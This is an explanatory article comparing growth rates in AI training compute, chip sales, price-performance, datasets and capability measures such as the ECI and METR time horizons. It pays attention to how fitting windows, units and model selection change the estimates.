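# Which parts of AI are growing fastest: compute, data, efficiency, price and capability compared

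## What is measured, and how a growth rate is worked out

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence through many quantities, including the computation used to build a model, the chips the industry buys, the price of a given result, the amount of text models process, and models' test scores. These quantities change at very different rates. According to *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard from the nonprofit Epoch AI, the computation used to build the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grows about 50% a year.

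A developer trains a language model once, by running a large body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The developer then runs the finished model repeatedly to answer requests, which is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and customers usually pay by the token. Testers measure the model's ability by scoring it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

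The measures fall into four kinds. Inputs are what a developer has to buy, collect or hire: compute, training data, chips, electric power and researchers. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Efficiency measures relate an input to a result. Algorithmic efficiency rises when the same result takes fewer FLOP, and chip performance per dollar rises when the same money buys more FLOP/s. Another efficiency measure is the price of a fixed capability, which is the lowest price a customer can pay for a given benchmark score on a given date. This price can fall while the cost of the best result (running the top-scoring model of the day on a benchmark) rises.

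A third kind of measure covers use and spending, with figures for tokens processed, revenue and investment in data centres. The last kind covers capability, using single benchmarks and two summary figures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Both are used mainly to track frontier models, the most capable available at a given date.

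These quantities overlap. Training compute is roughly money spent times FLOP per dollar, so the compute figure already includes any improvement in chip performance per dollar, and the two are not separate evidence of progress.

### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Most of these quantities grow by multiplication, so the natural way to state their speed is a growth factor: the number g by which the quantity multiplies in a year, written for example 5×/year. A doubling time carries the same information. After T months the quantity has multiplied by g^(T/12). Set that equal to 2, take logarithms, and the result is

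doubling time in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln g

A third form counts orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A quantity with growth factor g gains log₁₀ g OOM a year. Epoch AI gives its November 2026 rates in all three forms, and the formula reproduces them:

| What grows | Growth factor | Doubling time | OOM per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5×/year | 8.32 / 1.609 = 5.2 months | 0.70 |
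| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5×/year | 8.32 / 0.916 = 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49×/year | 8.32 / 0.399 = 20.9 months (1.7 years) | 0.17 |

(8.32 is 12 · ln 2.)

Growth factors multiply and orders of magnitude add, so growth rates can be roughly checked against each other. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5×/year. Multiplying this by the 1.49×/year growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2×/year, close to the 5×/year growth in training compute. These figures cover different periods, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

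The differences between these rates compound quickly. Over four years, growth of 5× per year multiplies a quantity by 625, 2.5× per year by 39, and 1.49× per year by just under 5. The chip performance a dollar buys therefore takes about four years to grow as much as training compute grows in one.

The formula can also be reversed to convert a doubling time into an annual growth factor, g = 2^(12/T), but the result can be unrealistic. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, put the recent doubling time of OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI programs that write and run code over many steps) at roughly one month. That gives an annual factor of 2^12, or about 4,100× (arithmetic). Growth that fast could hardly last a year, so the rate describes only the recent period over which it was measured.

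### Fitting the line, and choosing what to fit it to

Because real data are scattered, analysts plot the logarithm of each value against its date and find the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, log₁₀ y = a + b·t, where y is the value, t is the time in years and 10^b is the annual growth factor. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an analysis of models up to May 2024, fits its trends this way. It also includes many alternative fits, so readers can see how much the analyst's choices matter.

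The simplest choice is the window. Take an invented series, the computing power that some industry buys each year:

| Year | Amount | Growth on the year before | log₁₀ of the amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 6× | 1.78 |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5× | 2.18 |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5× | 2.57 |
| 5 | 938 | 2.5× | 2.97 |

A line through all five points has a slope of 0.474, which is 3.0×/year. A line through the last four has a slope of 0.398, which is 2.5×/year. Comparing only the first and last values gives 3.1×/year. The series has no measurement error, and growth has been exactly 2.5×/year for the last three years, yet including the first point raises the fitted rate from 2.5× to 3.0×. Projecting these two rates four years ahead gives forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

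Chip sales show much the same pattern. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5×/year since 2024, after roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led the build-out and demand surged following the release of ChatGPT. A January 2026 summary of the institute's earlier work, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gave 3.3×/year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. That older estimate includes the 2023 surge, which the newer one leaves out. Some of the gap may also come from definitions, because the older headline was about capacity and the newer one is about each quarter's additions to it.

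The measured growth rate can depend heavily on the time window. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon doubles every 196 days for models since 2019 (with older estimates filling in the years before 2023), every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. These doubling times convert to annual growth of about 3.6×, 6.9× and 17×. A growth rate quoted without its window could therefore be off by a factor of nearly five. The faster growth since 2024 may reflect a real acceleration or a few strong models in a small sample, because the updated estimates include only 11 models that set a record when they came out.

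A growth rate measured over a long period is less affected by noise but combines eras that may have grown at different rates, while one measured over a short period reflects current conditions but is less certain. For notable models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used ones), Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1×/year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, the estimate was 4.4×/year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. An error in a single data point also distorts the rate more over a short period. If a rate is calculated from two values and the later one is three times too high, the annual growth factor will be 1.44 times too high over three years and 1.12 times too high over ten.

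The growth rate also depends on which models are included. A fit over all models describes the field, while a fit over record-setters, or over a "running top 10" of the largest models at each date, describes the frontier. In the same Epoch AI analysis, the training compute of the top 10 grew 5.3×/year between 2010 and May 2024, against 4.1×/year for notable models overall. Among language models the gap was wider and reversed, with growth of 9.5×/year for all notable models since June 2017 but about 5×/year for the ten largest after mid-2020. Language models had started small and grew faster while catching up with the largest systems in other branches of AI, a pace they could not sustain once they had caught up.

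Replacing the top 10 with a top 5 or a top 20 made little difference, leaving the 2010–2024 rate between 5.15× and 5.44×. But including two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the estimate of frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2×/year to 3.3×/year. Both systems play the board game Go, and their training consisted largely of simulated games.

A series that keeps only record-holders can never fall. Epoch AI tracks the largest single AI data centre in this way and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That rate applies only to the largest site, and ordinary sites may not be growing at all.

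Analysts can also fit two line segments that meet at a break point. They try every possible date for the break and keep the one with the best Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Epoch AI excluded breaks that left fewer than ten models on either side. For the ten largest language models, a line without a break gives 10×/year. Adding a break in mid-2020 lowers the recent rate to 5.0×/year, or 6.7×/year if the line can jump as well as bend. For notable language models in general, allowing a jump gives 71×/year, with an interval from 3.9× to 9,773×, because the break falls in November 2022 and the models released after that fit almost any slope. The analysts kept the plain exponential for this group, since it scored better.

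The intervals come from a procedure called the bootstrap. A computer draws models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, to make a sample of the original size, then refits the line. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 90% of the resulting slopes form the 90% interval. The interval accounts for chance in which models are in the dataset, but not for the choice of window or for errors that many data points share. Doubling every compute estimate would not change the growth rate. But if only the estimates for recent models with little public information were too high, the growth rate would be too high as well, and the interval would not reflect that error.

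Some errors grow over time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a term that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, so the trend became slightly flatter even though no new tests were run.

### Who keeps the records, and from what evidence

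Few of these numbers are measured directly. The exceptions are posted token prices, and benchmark scores when an outside tester runs the model. Figures for revenue, staffing and internal usage come mostly from the companies themselves. Training compute, chips in service and power capacity are mostly estimates, some good and some rough.

The main source on training compute is Epoch AI's database, which covers over 3,700 models from 1950 onwards, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Where a developer publishes the figure, the database records it. Otherwise Epoch AI prefers to count operations. For the usual kind of language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. The 6 is two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model plus four on the way back. As a fallback, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware, as number of chips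 × time × peak FLOP/s × the fraction of the peak that the run achieved, which is typically 30 to 50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI reported that ImageGPT took 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds in a day, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Every estimate has a confidence label. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each at 90% confidence. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. When even those details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. It warns that these entries must be excluded from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the results would partly reflect the relationship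 assumed in making the estimates.

Chip makers do not consistently publish unit sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so these figures are also estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the quarterly revenue in the company's accounts, splits it among chip types using remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. This agreement is decent for estimates based on revenue and press reports, but a 15% error in the newest and most powerful chips directly affects the recent growth rate. The evidence for other makers is weaker. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Google's own chips on the earnings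 of Google's supplier Broadcom and a guess at production cost, and its estimates for Huawei combine volume figures from outside analysts.

Epoch AI buys satellite images of data centres and reads their building and air-quality permits to estimate how much power they draw. It counts cooling units and fans, because nearly all of that power leaves as heat. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the same method first gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts had misidentified the type of cooling. They believe that 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They infer the likely chips from the power, then convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing the chips' total peak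 8-bit performance by that of one H100. As of 6 November 2026, the records covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, so they are better suited to following individual sites than to totalling the industry.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability with tasks attempted by both people and AI agents. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks, runs AI agents on each task six times, and fits a curve linking the agents' success rate to the time the humans needed. The success rates are measured, but some of the human times are estimates, especially for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had human timings for 5 and used estimates for the rest. The newest models' figures depend on these long tasks. METR marks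 anything above 16 hours as unreliable, and METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, more for recent models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker in May 2026, the tracker had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The company Artificial Analysis runs models itself and records both their scores and what customers pay. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for 25%. Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index, because changing the evaluations changes what the score measures. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* covers the speed and price of model services for customers, who are often charged one price for input tokens and another for output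 tokens. These prices are among the most reliable data in the field.

Some apparently independent figures also include developers' own claims. The ECI uses benchmark results from developers' reports alongside outside ones, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select flattering results. It therefore adds results from its own test runs and from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This reduces the effect of selective reporting but doesn't address developers training their models towards particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI also acknowledges.

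What the trackers follow has also changed. When Epoch AI launched its dashboard in 2023, it covered training compute, model size, data, hardware efficiency, algorithmic improvement and investment, all inputs to a model. The 7 June 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* covered much the same topics, with sections on dataset size and the remaining stock of public text, on algorithmic progress and on models trained on biological data. It had no capability index, chip sales or data centres. By 5 November 2026, the six headline figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* were the ECI, the computing power of newly sold chips, training compute, the time it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, the size of the largest data centre, and chip performance per dollar. Only training compute remained in roughly its old form. The 2024 hardware figure measured raw FLOP/s across 47 chip models,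 while the 2026 figure measures the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips, so the two can't be combined into one series. Dataset size and algorithmic efficiency no longer have headline rates, so comparing them with the rest requires separate studies that use other time windows and definitions.

### Multiples and points

Three of the four growth rates on the November 2026 dashboard are multiples, and the fourth is in points. Training compute grows 5× per year, while the ECI frontier rises 14 points per year. These figures alone don't show which is growing faster, because a multiple can't be compared directly with a gain in points.

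The question has no answer as it stands, because the units of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which it chose as convenient numbers. Had it chosen 1,300 and 1,500, the same progress would be 140 points a year. Percentages do not help, because the zero is arbitrary too. A gain of 14 points on a score of 150 is 9%, but subtracting 100 from every score would make the same gain 28% (own calculation). Epoch AI says that absolute slopes on this scale are meaningless and that only changes in slope are informative. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which is 2.3 times the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without step-by-step reasoning (own calculation). That comparison is fair because both slopes are on the same scale, but the 14 cannot fairly be compared with the 5.

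Compute growing 5×/year follows a straight line when measured in OOMs, rising 0.7 OOM a year. Saying that compute grows exponentially while ability grows only linearly therefore doesn't show that ability is falling behind, because the contrast comes from taking the logarithm of one quantity and not of the other.

A growth multiple depends on what is counted. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year when measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6× when measured by how much agentic inference (running models on long, many-step tasks) the chips could deliver. Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, but they depend on the tasks used. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work.

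Comparing speeds therefore requires a way to convert points into multiples, and the choice of conversion can decide the result. Epoch AI observed that, when the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, which works out to about 7×/year in task length, and capability would be growing faster than training compute.

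## Compute, data and model size in training

Training compute has the longest and best-documented record of any input to AI. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5×/year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. That range becomes wide when compounded over five years, with 4×/year multiplying compute by about 1,000 and 6×/year by about 7,800. For the five largest models at each date, the total rise is roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard.

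These figures cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of such runs with three developers' total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the runs. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose compute is especially uncertain. These are shares of dollars spent, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

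### Chips, running time and money

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for the largest models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth (arithmetic, from logarithms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More chips | 1.69×/year | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
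| Longer runs | 1.53×/year | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41×/year | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6×/year, somewhat below the 4.2×/year that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. The two figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3×/year. Chips may also have spent more of their time on useful work, but only 22 models had data on this, and the increase was slight, at 1.1×/year.

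The first two rows of the table imply that chip-hours per run grew about 2.6×/year. Training costs grew at a similar rate. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4×/year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. The cost of a chip-hour therefore seems to have stayed about the same over the period, while each chip-hour delivered more computation. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Other server parts made up 15–22% of the cost, the network connecting the chips 9–13%, and energy 2–6%.

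Epoch AI's current figure for training costs is higher, at 3.5×/year. Multiplying it by the 1.49×/year growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 gives 5.2×/year, as calculated in the previous section. With an older Epoch AI figure for performance per dollar, 1.35×/year, the result is 4.7×/year. Both results fall within the 4× to 6× interval, so they are consistent with the compute trend but can't narrow it down. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts growth over the past decade at 2.5×/year for hardware investment and 1.5×/year for compute per dollar, which together give roughly the 4×/year it quotes for the largest training runs.

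Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI later estimated the cost of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at around $500 million. If the two estimates are comparable, growth of 3.5× per year from that level would have taken the cost of the largest run past $1 billion by early 2026 (our calculation).

Running time is the factor most likely to stop growing soon. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that their training runs had lengthened by about 1.4×/year. Very long runs are wasteful because chips and algorithms improve while the run is under way. Suppose a developer fixes a release date and trains for L years. The run has to start L years earlier, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is their combined rate of improvement. The useful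 work is then proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3×/year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×/year. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 per year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simplified derivation reproduces Epoch AI's own central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

At the current pace, runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5×/year to about 3.6×/year (calculated). Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, if they can get them. So far, the leading companies have obtained more chips partly by increasing their share of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch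 AI expects that share to rise and notes that, once it is large, these companies' compute could not grow much faster than total chip production.

### How earlier estimates fared

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) popularised this kind of measurement. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× per year. That pace did not last. If it had, the largest run would have grown from GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the release of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 (arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirtieth as much.

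The choice of models explains some of the error. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the two Go-playing systems that the previous section treated as outliers. Epoch AI found that including them makes growth before their release look faster. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, whose work led to Epoch AI's database, reported a lower rate of about 4×/year for notable models between 2010 and 2022, and slower growth for the largest models from 2016. Epoch AI's 2024 update, with three times as many compute estimates, left the 4×/year figure almost unchanged.

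Growth in frontier training compute seems to have slowed around 2018. One explanation is that researchers had been running experiments far smaller than their hardware allowed, and could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it.

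Epoch AI checked its 4–5×/year estimate by using it to extrapolate from GPT-3 to later models. This gave 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4–8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, in line with estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The test is less demanding than it looks, because the data behind the 4–5× rate included those later models. An analyst in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2×/year for notable models and 6.9×/year for the frontier. Extrapolating at those rates gives about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra (calculated here), a fifteenfold range that includes the 5 × 10²⁵ estimate.

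### GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

Until GPT-5, each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke that pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. GPT-5 probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

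Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it for particular uses. Until 2024, most language models received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to benefit from much more post-training by using reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other fields, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, learn to work through a problem in steps before answering.

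Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. The reduction varies by benchmark, and the estimate rests on limited data. Time pressure is probably why OpenAI did not apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Experiments on large models are slow, suitable training problems take time to write, and competitors were gaining ground, especially in coding.

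Reinforcement learning could grow extremely fast because it started so small. One estimate that Epoch AI cites is that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold in a year. The effect on a model with 100 units of pre-training and one unit of post-training would be as follows (arithmetic):

| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
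| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles the total, so training compute for the best models could stay almost flat while reinforcement learning expanded rapidly. The table also shows why that expansion had to slow. By the eighth month, another tenfold increase would need more than five times the previous total compute. Epoch AI said in September 2025 that growth at that rate could hardly last much more than a year. For 2026, the arithmetic gives only an upper limit, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a run, it can't grow much faster than the run as a whole.

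A developer's training costs can also rise faster than its measured training compute when it shifts spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because each dollar then buys fewer FLOP. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assumed that a run achieves 15–35% of the chips' peak speed in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning.

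The 5×/year trend follows the largest models, whether or not they are the best, so GPT-5 alone does not refute it. The best models had already fallen behind this trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of under 1.6×/year, while growth of 5×/year would have produced a 56-fold increase. Anyone comparing compute with capability has to choose between the largest models and the best ones, and over this period the choice changes the compute growth rate about threefold.

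Even the record for training compute has grown more slowly than the headline rate. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the largest known run in Epoch AI's online summary as of September 2026. That is about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the record grew about 3.9×/year. The same calculation from GPT-3 gives 4.2×/year. Each rate uses only two models, and both are near the bottom of the 4× to 6× interval.

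Little information is available about training runs in 2026. Extrapolating growth of 5× per year, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026 and about 4 × 10²⁷ by November. Epoch AI's September summary listed nothing near that size, but it may have been out of date, since the largest data centre it listed had 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the figure on the November dashboard. Developers of closed models often don't publish the information needed to estimate training compute, so a larger run could have taken place without appearing in the records. After Grok-3 became the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The same lack of disclosure makes that projection hard to check.

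Enough hardware exists for a training run on the trend line. The largest data centre on the November dashboard has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, they would complete 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 104 days, well within the nine-month limit on useful runs. A company would have to use the whole site for one model, and this calculation is not evidence that any company has done so. Still, the available hardware makes a return to faster growth plausible. Epoch AI predicted such a return in 2025, when it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a sound estimate of its training compute would directly test that forecast.

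### How to divide compute between parameters and data

In symbols, the previous section's formula for a language model's training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The early very large models were trained on little text for their size. Gopher, which DeepMind described in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter.

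In 2022 another DeepMind team worked out a better balance. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Minimising the loss while holding 6ND fixed gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The fitted exponents α and β were similar, and if they are equal, the condition makes the ratio D/N constant. Parameters and tokens should then each grow in proportion to the square root of compute. The team's best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. They used it to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of Gopher and outperformed it with about the same compute.

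Under this rule, a fivefold increase in compute calls for √5 ≈ 2.2 times as many parameters and 2.2 times as much text. The dataset figures that Epoch AI publishes alongside its compute estimates make it possible to check both the formula and the rule (ratios and 6ND are arithmetic):

| Model | Date | Parameters | Data points (trillions) | Data points per parameter | 6ND | Epoch AI's compute estimate |
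| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 | 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2-70B | Jul 2023 | 70 billion | 2 | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3-70B | Apr 2024 | 70 billion | 15 | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 16 | 40 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
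| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 22 billion active | 36 | 1,640 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

The formula comes within about 20% of every estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, in the last row, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Only the active parameters count towards compute, so using all 235 billion would give a figure more than ten times too high. Growth in "model size" is therefore ambiguous for recent models, because total parameters can rise greatly while the compute per token stays the same.

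Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the data that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. That ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. With the same training compute, Meta could have followed the ratio and trained a model of about 260 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens (our calculation). That model would probably have predicted text somewhat better, but it would have needed almost four times as much compute to process each token. Running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times its training data, which is 45 trillion tokens for Llama 3-70B. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good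 reason to train a smaller model for longer.

### How fast datasets have grown

Epoch AI currently puts the growth of language-model datasets at 3.7× per year, well above the 2.2× per year that the square-root rule implies when compute grows 5× per year. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the published dataset table covers models from September 2010 to August 2025 and includes many small early systems, some of which used fewer than a million words.

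Comparing large models gives a lower rate of data growth. GPT-3 (May 2020) had a dataset of 370 billion data points and Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) had 16 trillion, so data grew about 2.5×/year. Measuring from GPT-3 to GPT-4 or Qwen3 gives nearly the same result. Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, compute grew 3.2×/year. Under the rule, data and parameters would each have grown 1.8×/year, but parameters grew only 1.2×/year (all growth rates are calculated).

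Much of that imbalance was a one-time correction. GPT-3's compute implies that it processed about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters. Llama 3.1-405B used about 40 tokens per parameter. On a logarithmic scale, the move from GPT-3's ratio to 20 accounts for more than three-quarters of that increase. The best ratio also varies with the text and the model's design, so a ratio of 40 may still be efficient. If the largest models keep roughly the same ratio from now on, their data should grow roughly as the square root of compute.

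The unit is another source of error. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart based on Epoch AI's records, describes the data points for language models as tokens in one place and words in another. A word is about one and a third tokens. If older entries count words and newer ones count tokens, the change of unit would raise the annual growth factor by about 7% over four years (the fourth root of 4/3). The series also counts only unique data points, so its figure is smaller than D in the compute formula when a model is trained on the same text several times, and larger when training ends before the whole dataset has been used, as with GPT-3.

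### The supply of text

The supply of text limits how long datasets can keep growing. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date moved later partly because of evidence that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and other edited sources, and that training on the same text several times is useful.

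Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, from April 2025, are about an eighth of that central estimate. By our calculation, the largest datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026 if they grew at 3.7×/year, or in the second half of 2027 if they grew at 2.5×/year, the rate for the large models. Epoch AI's table already lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. That entry is hard to interpret because a smaller OpenAI model released the same day has 23 trillion, and either total could include repeated or machine-written text.

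The limit would slow pre-training before stopping it. Developers could keep the text fixed and add parameters, but the B/D^β term in the loss formula would not shrink, so each increase in compute would reduce the loss by less. They could also accept lower-quality text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. Private documents, images and video would add more data.

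Most attention has gone to synthetic data, which is text written by models. A strong model can rewrite existing documents, produce worked solutions or answer questions for a weaker model to learn from. Reinforcement learning also creates new training material, because the model learns from its own attempts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from interaction with simulations and the real world could let developers get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly. The argument is strongest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, a model can more easily learn to repeat its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning also needs suitable problems, and Epoch AI says a shortage of them could hold back training compute.

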